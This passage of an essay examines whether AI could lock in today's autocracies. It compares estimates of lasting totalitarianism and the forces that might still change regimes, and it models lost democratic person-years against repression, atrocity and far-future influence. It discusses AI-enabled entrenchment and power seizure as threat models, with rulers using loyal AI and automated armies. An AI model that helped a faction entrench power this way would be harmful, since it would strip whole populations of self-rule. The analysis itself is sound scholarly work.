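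However, some of the same technologies could make societies less stable. MacAskill expects people to be able to rewrite their own beliefs and design the minds that come after them, and he counts both as ways for values to persist. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of his essay, objected that they would cause instability instead. A ruler could use such technology to make his heirs loyal, but he or his heirs could also use it to change their own beliefs completely. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays also argued that societies might become stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he called lock-in one of the weakest points in the series and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

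MacAskill is also more concerned with whether values persist than with whether a particular regime does. He adopts a definition from Finnveden and his coauthors, in which lock-in happens when the range of likely long-run outcomes becomes much narrower, even if governments keep changing within that range. So he could be right about lock-in even if the regime map changed a great deal.

### Estimates of lasting totalitarianism

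In Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5 percent chance of a lasting totalitarian world government. One path that particularly worried him was that states would unite against exaggerated dangers and their union would later turn totalitarian.

His estimate depends almost entirely on whether countries merge. In a passage that 80,000 Hours reproduces, he raises it to 25 percent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number doesn't fall at all. Both figures are for a world government, which could hardly exist while all the present countries stayed independent, so the 0.1 percent is almost no evidence about whether today's autocracies could each last a thousand years as separate countries.

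Clare first put the chance that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. He multiplied a 10 percent chance that someone invents AI with a decisive advantage, a 3 percent chance that the first state to have it is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1 percent chance that the state makes its rule permanent. 80,000 Hours updated the profile after feedback, and the current version puts the chance at about 1 in 330 over roughly the next century. This is the product of a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone tries, and a 5 percent chance that they gain a decisive advantage and succeed. The new figure is about a hundred times the old one, although there was little new evidence. Clare says he is very unsure of these numbers, and both estimates are best read as rough judgments.

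Both calculations also leave out the outcome most relevant to foreclosure, in which an autocracy entrenches itself for good without dominating the rest of the world. Critics of the original figure objected that such a regime could still oppress a large part of humanity indefinitely within its own borders. They also doubted that other countries would unite against it, because autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. Clare writes that entrenchment in one powerful country "may be the most likely way totalitarianism could shape the long-term future". Yet his current estimate of 5 percent covers only a regime that gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. The chance of permanent entrenchment without such an advantage must be added to that figure, and could easily be larger than 5 percent.

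### What could still unfreeze a country

A regime that has full control of its population still faces pressure from other countries and from leaders who change their minds. AI would strengthen some of these pressures and weaken others.

**War.** Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Wars of conquest have since become rare. Clare counts almost no open attempts to take large territories in the past fifty years, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests such wars could return. If AI favors attackers, weak autocracies will be less secure, but the conqueror will decide what replaces them. After 1945, the Western Allies set up a democracy in their part of Germany, while the Soviet Union set up a dictatorship in its part. If AI favors defenders, rulers will have little to fear from foreign armies.

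Governments also change because they fear falling behind rivals. Finnveden and his coauthors cite Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the shogunate hurried to rearm. By 1868 it had fallen, although democracy did not follow.

AI would create a new version of this problem. A regime that wants to last forever might prefer older AI systems whose loyalty it has tested thoroughly, and might keep them from learning anything that could change their aims. Finnveden and colleagues note that someone else could threaten such a regime by developing better AI. A world government could forbid that, but a single country can't stop its rivals from improving their systems. It would have to adopt new systems before it was sure it could control them, or grow weaker relative to its rivals. As long as AI keeps advancing, this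 seems to be the strongest reason to doubt that a national regime could become permanent.

**Unequal growth.** Rivalry becomes more dangerous when economies grow at different speeds. If two equally rich countries grow by 3 and 2 percent a year, the first will be about 1.6 times as rich as the second after fifty years. If AI raises those rates to 30 and 20 percent, the first will be about 55 times as rich after the same period. Few governments could remain independent next to a hostile neighbor with 55 times their resources, unless defense took very few resources.

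Rapid growth from AI would tend to change which countries are democratic and which are autocratic, at least for a time. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, and it could then impose either democracy or autocracy on them. He also expects technological change to slow eventually, as fewer discoveries remain. After that, unequal growth might no longer change whatever regime map had emerged.

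**The elite's aims can change.** Leaders sometimes decide they want a different kind of country, especially after a succession. Extending rulers' lives might not prevent many successions. Finnveden and his coauthors cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

AI could permanently fix a regime's goals only if its rulers gave up their own freedom to change them. Finnveden and his coauthors acknowledge that perhaps almost no one would want to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. A ruler who keeps that freedom can still choose democracy, and AI might make that choice safer for him. Hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991 because his reforms threatened them. A reformer with a loyal automated army would have less to fear from such a coup. As AI closed the other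 routes to democracy, democratization would depend more on whether the few people in control changed their minds, and most of them would have good reasons not to.

Democracies can press autocracies to change by setting an attractive example, attaching conditions to aid and trade, or imposing sanctions. Their influence depends on staying richer than the autocracies. If the best AI remains in democratic countries, the gap in wealth could grow, and autocracies might need the democracies' technology. If autocracies automate just as successfully, their elites will have less to envy. Automation would also leave fewer officials whose loss of faith in the regime could bring it down.

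Clare expects other countries to resist any attempt at permanent rule, which is partly why he puts its chance of success so low. This expectation is reasonable for a regime that threatens its neighbors, but less so for one that stays within its borders, because democracies already trade with many autocracies and seldom try to remove their rulers. Outside pressure would also weaken as the number of democracies fell.

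### Decades, centuries or without end

AI could hold most of today's autocracies in place for a few decades without any of the mechanisms described in *AGI and Lock-in*. Even if 1 percent of autocracies democratized each year, half would remain after 69 years. Stopping transitions entirely would be much harder. If AI cut the annual rate to 0.2 percent, about nine of the 92 autocracies would still democratize within fifty years. The Chinese evidence makes a slowdown plausible, but no one has shown that AI affects transitions at all, let alone that much.

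Autocrats may need to hold on for only a few more decades to reach much stronger technology. In August 2025, Forethought cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045. At a transition rate of 1 to 2 percent a year, between two-thirds and four-fifths of today's autocracies would last another twenty years without help from AI. If AGI arrived by 2045, most of today's autocrats or their successors would therefore still be in power. Their ability to use it to stay much longer would depend on whether they could get and control it.

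The best evidence that a freeze could last for centuries comes from history before democracy. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns ruled for more than 250 years, in a country with little foreign contact. More importantly, dictatorship was nearly universal before industrialization, although individual dynasties often fell. If Garfinkel is right that automation could undo what industrialization did for democracy, autocracy could last for centuries even if individual autocrats were often overthrown. This would require only an end to the conditions that made rulers concede the vote, not a perfectly loyal AI or an unchanging set of goals.

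That history supports the one-way slide much more than a freeze, because the same conditions would weaken existing democracies. The evidence is also indirect, since it depends on Garfinkel being right about why democracy spread and on machines replacing most workers and soldiers.

The argument that a freeze could be permanent is purely theoretical. Finnveden and his coauthors are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it gave up growth and new technology. They give at least a 20 percent chance that stability for a trillion years is feasible. 80,000 Hours was more skeptical in an earlier profile, judging that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would eventually end. The fall of every past regime is only weak evidence against permanence, because none of them had AI.

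Today's regime map is unlikely to become permanent, even if some political order does. For it to last, all 179 governments would have to stay secure against their own people, their own elites and one another, through what could be the fastest technological change in history. A world under one dominant power, or divided among a few, could break down in far fewer ways.

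## Is the loss of future democracy the chief cost of entrenchment?

Six billion people living under autocracy for a century add up to 600 billion person-years. Without AI, some of those years would have been democratic. If N people live under autocracy today, r is the transition rate and b is the breakdown rate, the simple model of the regime map gives them and their descendants

N × r/(r + b) × [T − (1 − e<sup>−(r + b)T</sup>)/(r + b)]

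person-years of democracy over T years. The term in square brackets shortens the period to allow for the decades it takes to approach the long-run share of democracies, r/(r + b).

Suppose the population stays at 6 billion, 2 percent of autocracies democratize each year and no new democracy ever fails. A century without transitions would then mean about 340 billion fewer person-years of democracy. If 1 percent of the new democracies break down each year, the loss falls to about 270 billion. The table gives the loss in billions of person-years if AI stops every transition. The last column counts each year as worth 1 percent less than the year before.

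| Transition rate | Breakdown rate | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 100 years, discounted at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 110 | 341 | 905 | 189 |
| 2% | 1% | 96 | 273 | 667 | 155 |
| 1% | 2% | 48 | 137 | 333 | 77 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 26 | 76 | 192 | 43 |

The third row is closest to recent experience. Its 137 billion person-years amount to about 23 years of democracy in every hundred.

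All these figures apply only if AI stops transitions completely. If it only halved the transition rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent, the loss over a century would be about 61 billion person-years. If China would never have democratized anyway, each figure in the table would be nearly a quarter lower.

Discounting matters most over long periods. Economists discount future money partly because later generations will probably be richer, which is a poor reason to care less about their political rights. But a discount rate can also represent the yearly chance that a war or another upheaval ends the entrenchment. With the rates in the third row and no discounting, each further century adds about 200 billion person-years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the first century counts for 30 billion person-years and all later centuries together add only about 3 billion, so someone who discounts this heavily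 has little reason to worry about whether entrenchment is permanent.

### Does democracy make people richer?

The loss also depends on how much better a year of democracy is than a year of autocracy. One possible benefit is higher income. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) tracks 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 democratizations and 71 reversals. Dictatorships tend to fall during recessions, so the study had to account for new democracies starting out poor for reasons unrelated to democracy.

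"Democracy Does Cause Growth", a 2019 paper by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, compares countries with similar recent economic histories. A separate test in the paper uses regional waves of democratization, which can push a country towards democracy whatever the state of its own economy. Both methods suggest that 25 years after a transition, income per person is 20 to 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain comes slowly, and Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years. At a breakdown rate of 2 percent a year, about 40 percent of new democracies would fail within 25 years.

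In *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, Pesaran and Smith (2026) used the same data and found a much smaller gain. In this kind of model, the long-run effect equals the immediate effect divided by the speed at which an economy returns to its usual path after a disturbance. Acemoglu and his co-authors put the immediate effect at 0.79 percent and the speed at 3.7 percent a year, which gives a long-run gain of 21 percent. They assumed that all economies return to their usual paths at the same speed and respond in the same way to global trends.

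When Pesaran and Smith relaxed those assumptions, the immediate effect rose slightly, to between 0.95 and 1.5 percent. But the estimated speed rose to between 16 and 35 percent, so the long-run gain was only 4 to 6 percent, and so uncertain that it could be zero. The two teams therefore disagree more about how long any change to an economy lasts than about democracy.

Other studies have found mixed results. *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) also accounts for differences in how countries respond to global shocks, and it supports the original finding. *Does democracy cause growth?* (Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni, 2020) combined 188 studies and found a positive effect about a third as large as that of human capital.

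Some of the economic gain from democratization may come from how powerful countries treat democracies. In *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025), the gain after 15 years falls from 5.7 to 4.6 percent once the analysis includes countries' geopolitical alignment. The Cato Institute's *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth* reports that the effect generally becomes insignificant or negative after accounting for sanctions on autocracies. People under a sanctioned autocracy are poorer, but a change in foreign policy could help them without a change of regime.

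Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, argues that democracy has become an economic disadvantage. Narita estimates that being more democratic, by as much as Denmark is than Mexico, reduced annual growth by about 2.2 percentage points between 2001 and 2019. To test whether democracy caused the slower growth, Narita used historical influences on today's regimes, such as death rates among European colonists. But colonists also affected schools, trade and property law, so these influences may have changed growth in ways unrelated to democracy. The method also compares countries that already had different levels of democracy, whereas foreclosure concerns countries that would have become democracies. Narita found that countries that became more democratic also tended to grow more slowly, but could not show that democratization was the cause.

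A long-run income gain of around 5 percent from democracy seems a reasonable guess, though zero and 20 percent are both possible. If we assume that people value a year of life at four times a year's income, a 5 percent gain makes each year lived under democracy better by about 1 percent of a year of life, and a 20 percent gain makes it better by 5 percent.

### Child deaths, famine and war

Democracies might be expected to reduce child mortality because elected governments need the votes of the poor. *Where has democracy helped the poor* (2024) lists six studies that found lower infant or child mortality after democratic transitions and two that found little or no difference. In one of the two, *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, Ross argues that earlier researchers tended to leave out autocracies that had performed well. Once he included them and corrected other flaws, he found that democracy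 had little or no effect. Any study that leaves out these autocracies will have the same error, so six studies against two is weaker support for democracy than it looks.

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that wants to win the next election has to respond. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, while India had no famine on that scale after independence. But Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had. Democracies seem better at preventing disasters that everyone can see than at ending everyday deprivation.

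Established democracies have also almost never fought one another. This benefit requires both countries to be democracies, so the first few transitions in a region of autocracies may bring little of it. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries stuck partway through democratization were more likely to go to war than stable autocracies.

### Self-rule and people not yet born

An autocracy could in principle keep its people as rich, healthy and safe as a democracy would. Many philosophers think those people would still lose something, because they would have no equal say in who governs them. The loss is closer to one of standing than of personal influence, since a single vote almost never decides a national election. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers compare such people to a slave whose master is kind. The slave is unfree even if the master never interferes, because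 he depends on the master's goodwill.

In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) argues that anyone who values freedom today has the same reasons to value it for people who don't yet exist. By freedom he means the range and quality of the options open to a person. He lists authoritarian rule entrenched by AI among the events that could reduce this freedom for a very long time.

Most of his argument is instrumental. People need options because their wishes change and because they learn from one another's experiments. These reasons grow stronger over longer periods, since people in 2200 may want lives that no ruler today can foresee. He also argues, non-instrumentally, that respecting people as agents requires leaving each of them enough freedom. He links this to other philosophers' view that each generation has a right to govern itself and that earlier generations should not treat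 it paternalistically.

Schmidt's argument supports treating foreclosure as a serious harm, but not as the chief one. A resident of Dubai may have more options in daily life than a voter in a poor democracy, so a person can have more freedom, in Schmidt's sense, under autocracy than in a democracy. Schmidt also gives extra weight to people who have very little freedom. By that standard, helping someone in a prison camp now could matter more than giving a comfortable person in 2100 the vote.

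### Getting rid of a bad policy

Democracy's greatest value may be that it lets people undo mistakes. Voters can dismiss a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. Mao's Great Leap Forward shows what can happen when no one can do this. When his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in the summer of 1959, Mao purged him and continued the policy. The famine reached its worst the following year.

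Suppose, for illustration, that any government has a 0.5 percent chance each year of starting a ruinous policy. If voters end the policy after three years on average, the country spends about 1.5 percent of its time under such policies. If the policy lasts until the ruler dies or loses power, after fifteen years on average, the share is about 7 percent. Studies of average growth over a few decades can easily miss a benefit of democracy that comes mainly from avoiding rare disasters.

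Entrenchment would make disastrous policies harder to end than they are in today's autocracies. A coup or a party revolt can end such a policy even when it brings no democracy, but AI could prevent those too. Elections are an imperfect remedy, since voters sometimes punish governments for droughts and other misfortunes the governments didn't cause, and voters respond slowly to harms that fall on later generations. But elections give a country at least one peaceful way to change course without its rulers' consent.

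### Would democracy still be worth having after advanced AI?

Many of the lost democratic years would fall in a world with far more powerful AI, where the benefits measured since 1960 may not apply. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask whether five standard arguments for democracy would still hold in such a world. They think the argument that elections pool what many voters know would become weaker, because pooling will matter less if individual predictions become very accurate.

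They think the argument from correcting mistakes becomes stronger, because the future is more uncertain and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy for longer. Peaceful compromise also becomes more valuable if society contains more kinds of minds with more varied aims and conflict between them would be more destructive.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about public goods draws on selectorate theory, which explains government spending by how many supporters a leader needs. Suppose a ruler has $10 billion to spend. If he needs 500 supporters, he can give each of them $20 million. If he needs 5 million, each would get only $2,000, and roads or hospitals may win more support than cash. Goldstein and Salib see no reason for this logic to change. By this logic, an autocrat with automated police would need even fewer supporters and have even less reason to build hospitals, so the gap between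 autocracy and democracy would grow.

The fifth argument, from Acemoglu and Robinson, is that giving people the vote prevents revolution. This argument would no longer apply if the risk of revolution fell to zero, but Goldstein and Salib are unsure that the risk will fall that far, since new weapons could also help citizens threaten the state.

Goldstein and Salib are fairly optimistic that democracies would keep serving their citizens after machines replaced most workers. If citizens own the AI systems, the government depends on their taxes, and if one company owns everything, voters can tax it or break it up. Both arguments assume that elections already work. An autocracy that owned its AI would be much closer to the Gulf oil states, whose rulers, they agree, can safely ignore their people.

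They also warn that if AI systems could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters and buy the election. They suggest remedies, such as capping the AI share of the vote. A country that democratized in 2080 without solving such problems might gain much less than South Korea did in the 1980s. The case for counting a future democratic year at full value is therefore plausible, but it rests on theory rather than evidence.

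### Repression and atrocity

The violence of autocratic rule is a strong candidate for the chief cost. Its victims are alive now, they lose far more than the right to vote, and AI could increase their number.

The loss of future democracy includes some of the repression under entrenched autocracy. If a country would have democratized in 2050, torture by its police in 2060 is part of that loss. The separate harm to compare with it is the additional repression in years when the country would have been an autocracy anyway.

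Let v be the yearly harm to an average person of living in an ordinary autocracy instead of a democracy, and let x be the further harm if AI makes autocracy harsher. At the rates in the table's third row, 137 billion of the century's 600 billion person-years would have been democratic and 463 billion would have been autocratic. In billions of person-years, the two costs are

137 × (v + x) for the lost future, and 463 × x for harsher rule in the other years.

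The loss of future democracy is the larger harm only if x is less than about 0.4v. That limit rises to 5v if autocracies would have democratized at 2 percent a year and new democracies would have failed at 1 percent, so the ranking depends heavily on the transition rates. At the less favorable rates, which give the 0.4v limit, a longer period raises the limit only towards v, because two-thirds of countries would be autocracies in the long run even without AI.

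If AI mainly deters people from organizing, x could be small for most of the population, or even negative if secure rulers repress less. Mass killing changes the result. About a quarter of Cambodia's people died under the Khmer Rouge. If each victim lost 50 years of life, the average loss was 12.5 years for every person in the country. If a year of democracy rather than autocracy is worth an extra 1 percent of a year of life, that loss is as harmful as 1,250 years without democracy.

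At the same valuation, harsher rule would do more harm than the loss of future democracy if AI raised each autocracy's yearly chance of such an atrocity by more than about 1 in 3,000. Across the 92 autocracies, that increase would mean about one more atrocity on the scale of Cambodia's every thirty years. That rate is high by historical standards, but not absurd for governments that no longer need their people's labor or their soldiers' consent. If a year of self-rule is worth 5 percent of a year of life instead of 1 percent, the increase would have to be five times as large.

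### Influence over the far future

Entrenched autocrats might also help decide what happens to humanity over thousands of years, for example by writing the rules for settling space or choosing the values of powerful AI systems. Schmidt cites estimates of the number of future people that start at 10<sup>14</sup>. If each lives for 70 years, the century's loss of 137 billion person-years is only about 1/50,000 of the years they would live in total. So raising the chance that all of them live under autocracy by 1 in 50,000 would be as bad as the whole loss in the table's third row.

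Anyone who accepts that calculation should put influence over the far future first, but much of the calculation is doubtful. It assumes that humanity survives, that decisions made this century last almost indefinitely, and that we can tell which actions change the odds. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution has ever had the dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes.

Most autocrats would also have almost no say in matters such as the settlement of space. The ruler of Eritrea can deprive his people of democracy for a century without influencing it. China's leaders could have a great deal of influence. If AI prevents China from democratizing, over a billion people lose self-government, and the Communist Party keeps its share of power over what humanity decides next. Both harms would then result from foreclosure in one country, and the far-future harm could be larger than the direct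 harm in all the others.

### Danger to existing democracies

About 2.2 billion people live in democracies. At an annual breakdown rate of 2 percent and an annual transition rate of 1 percent, they and their descendants could expect about 120 billion person-years of democracy over the next century. So even if every democracy fell tomorrow and none recovered, the direct loss would be slightly smaller than the 137 billion person-years that people in today's autocracies would lose if those countries never democratized. Foreclosure alone would eliminate about 25 billion of the 120 billion, because democracies that broke down could no longer recover.

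This count understates the value of existing democracies. They give asylum to exiles and can press autocrats to hold elections, so if they fell, autocracies elsewhere would probably democratize less often. Entrenched autocrats could attack democracies, interfere in their elections or sell surveillance systems to their would-be dictators. If AI makes democracies much more likely to fail, protecting them may be the best way to preserve future democracy in other countries as well.

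A new seizure of power in a leading AI state is an extreme version of this danger. The United States has about 340 million people, so a century of dictatorship there would directly eliminate at most 34 billion person-years of democracy. But a faction that controlled the country's army and best AI might dominate other countries too. If it did, it could prevent democracy there as well as at home, and the total loss would exceed that from entrenching today's autocrats. The likelihood of such a seizure is very hard to estimate, whereas the autocrats who could entrench themselves are already in office.

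### Transitions that fail or turn violent

Foreclosing democratization would also prevent some disasters. In 2011, Syrians protested against Bashar al-Assad, and his government's violent response led to a civil war that killed roughly half a million people. If surveillance had stopped the first protests, Syria would have remained a brutal dictatorship but might have avoided the war. An assessment of entrenchment has to count preventing such wars as a benefit, even though Assad's government bears most of the blame for this one.

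Suppose every attempt to democratize carries a 5 percent chance of a war that kills 1 percent of the population, and half of all attempts fail, so each success takes two attempts on average. If each person killed loses 50 years of life, the expected loss per success is 0.05 years of life per person. If each year of democracy is better by 1 percent of a year of life, a new democracy that lasts 30 years brings a gain of 0.3 years per person, six times the expected loss. If each year is better by only 0.1 percent, the gain is 0.03 years, which is smaller than the loss.

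The violence therefore doesn't overturn the argument unless democracy is worth very little or wars are much more common than in this example. But it weakens the argument in countries where an uprising would probably lead to civil war. Negotiated transitions such as Spain's are worth more than the average transition, and a policy that kept them possible would preserve most of the benefit at a lower risk.

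### Autocracies that govern well

Singapore is richer and safer than nearly every democracy, although V-Dem counts it as an autocracy. China's government has presided over the largest fall in poverty in history. Defenders of such systems argue that officials who don't face elections can plan decades ahead and carry out unpopular reforms. Findings by Ross and Narita give this view some support. If it is right, v could be close to zero in a well-run autocracy, and the only loss would be self-rule, which some people value much less than security or prosperity.

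However, the party that oversaw China's growth also caused its famine, and few of the 92 autocracies resemble Singapore. People under autocracy can't choose competent rulers, and entrenchment would keep in power whoever rules when the technology arrives.

Goldstein and Salib use invented numbers to illustrate the risk of relying on good rulers. In their example, a small group of well-meaning people seizes power and has a 20 percent chance of achieving half of the best possible future, for an expected result of 10 percent, while democracy is certain to achieve 45 percent. The conclusion depends on the numbers they chose, and a defender of Singapore's government would choose others. But whatever the numbers, citizens who can't remove their rulers have no remedy if those rulers govern badly.

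### A harm that no one can observe

The calculation already accounts for the uncertainty of future transitions, because it multiplies the benefit of democratization by the chance that each country would have democratized. Some people give lost transitions less weight because we can't name a country that AI has kept from democratizing, whereas we can name a journalist who is in prison today. If they mean only that the transitions were uncertain, they are counting that uncertainty twice.

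One better version of this objection is that we don't know the chances of democratization themselves, and China's transition rate is the clearest example. A cautious person could reasonably prefer to prevent a harm whose size is known. This uncertainty is a reason for less confidence in the ranking, but the true loss could be either larger or smaller than the estimate.

The other version comes from Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Different political histories lead different couples to meet and have children. After a few generations, the people living under an entrenched autocracy would never have existed if their country had democratized, so it is hard to say foreclosure made them worse off. Schmidt avoids this problem by arguing that we owe duties to whoever lives in the future rather than to particular individuals. Readers who reject that answer can still count losses to people already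 alive. In the table's third row, 48 of the 137 billion person-years fall in the first fifty years, and many of the people affected have already been born.

Researchers can sometimes estimate an alternative history for a single country. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) concludes that Benin's economy would have shrunk between the early 1990s and 2018 if the country had not democratized. Such an estimate requires a good comparison country, and there is none for China. Benin has since become an autocracy again, but its people still had years of democracy.

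### When the lost future comes first

For a typical autocracy, the loss of future democracy is the largest harm from entrenchment if three conditions hold: the country would otherwise have had at least a 1 percent chance of democratizing each year, AI keeps that chance near zero for at least several decades, and AI makes autocratic rule worse by well under half of the ordinary gap between autocracy and democracy. If the annual chance would have been higher, the loss of democracy can remain the largest harm even if AI makes rule much harsher than that. Placing a high value on self-rule has a similar effect, because it widens the gap between autocracy and democracy.

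Present repression is a greater harm than the loss of future democracy if AI makes mass killing appreciably more likely, or if AI delays democracy by only a decade or so. It is also the greater harm where a country had almost no chance of democratizing, as may be true of North Korea. People who think we owe more to identifiable victims than to future generations will reach the same conclusion about many other countries.

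Influence over the far future is the most serious concern for anyone who counts all future people equally and thinks today's rulers could shape their lives. On that view, the result depends mostly on whether the few autocracies with advanced AI democratize, and hardly at all on the other ninety or so. The danger to existing democracies is the most serious concern if their fall is much more likely than a near-complete halt to democratization, or if democratization elsewhere depends on their survival.

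These rankings often lead to the same policies. Schmidt argues that protecting freedom now is usually the best way to protect it later, because institutions tend to persist. Keeping organizers out of prison, for example, reduces repression today and keeps a route to democracy open. But the aims sometimes conflict. A foreign government might offer an autocrat trade and policing technology in return for releasing a thousand prisoners. The offer may be worth making if the prisoners' suffering is the main concern, but people who put the lost future first should probably oppose it if the technology would help the regime stay in power for another fifty years.
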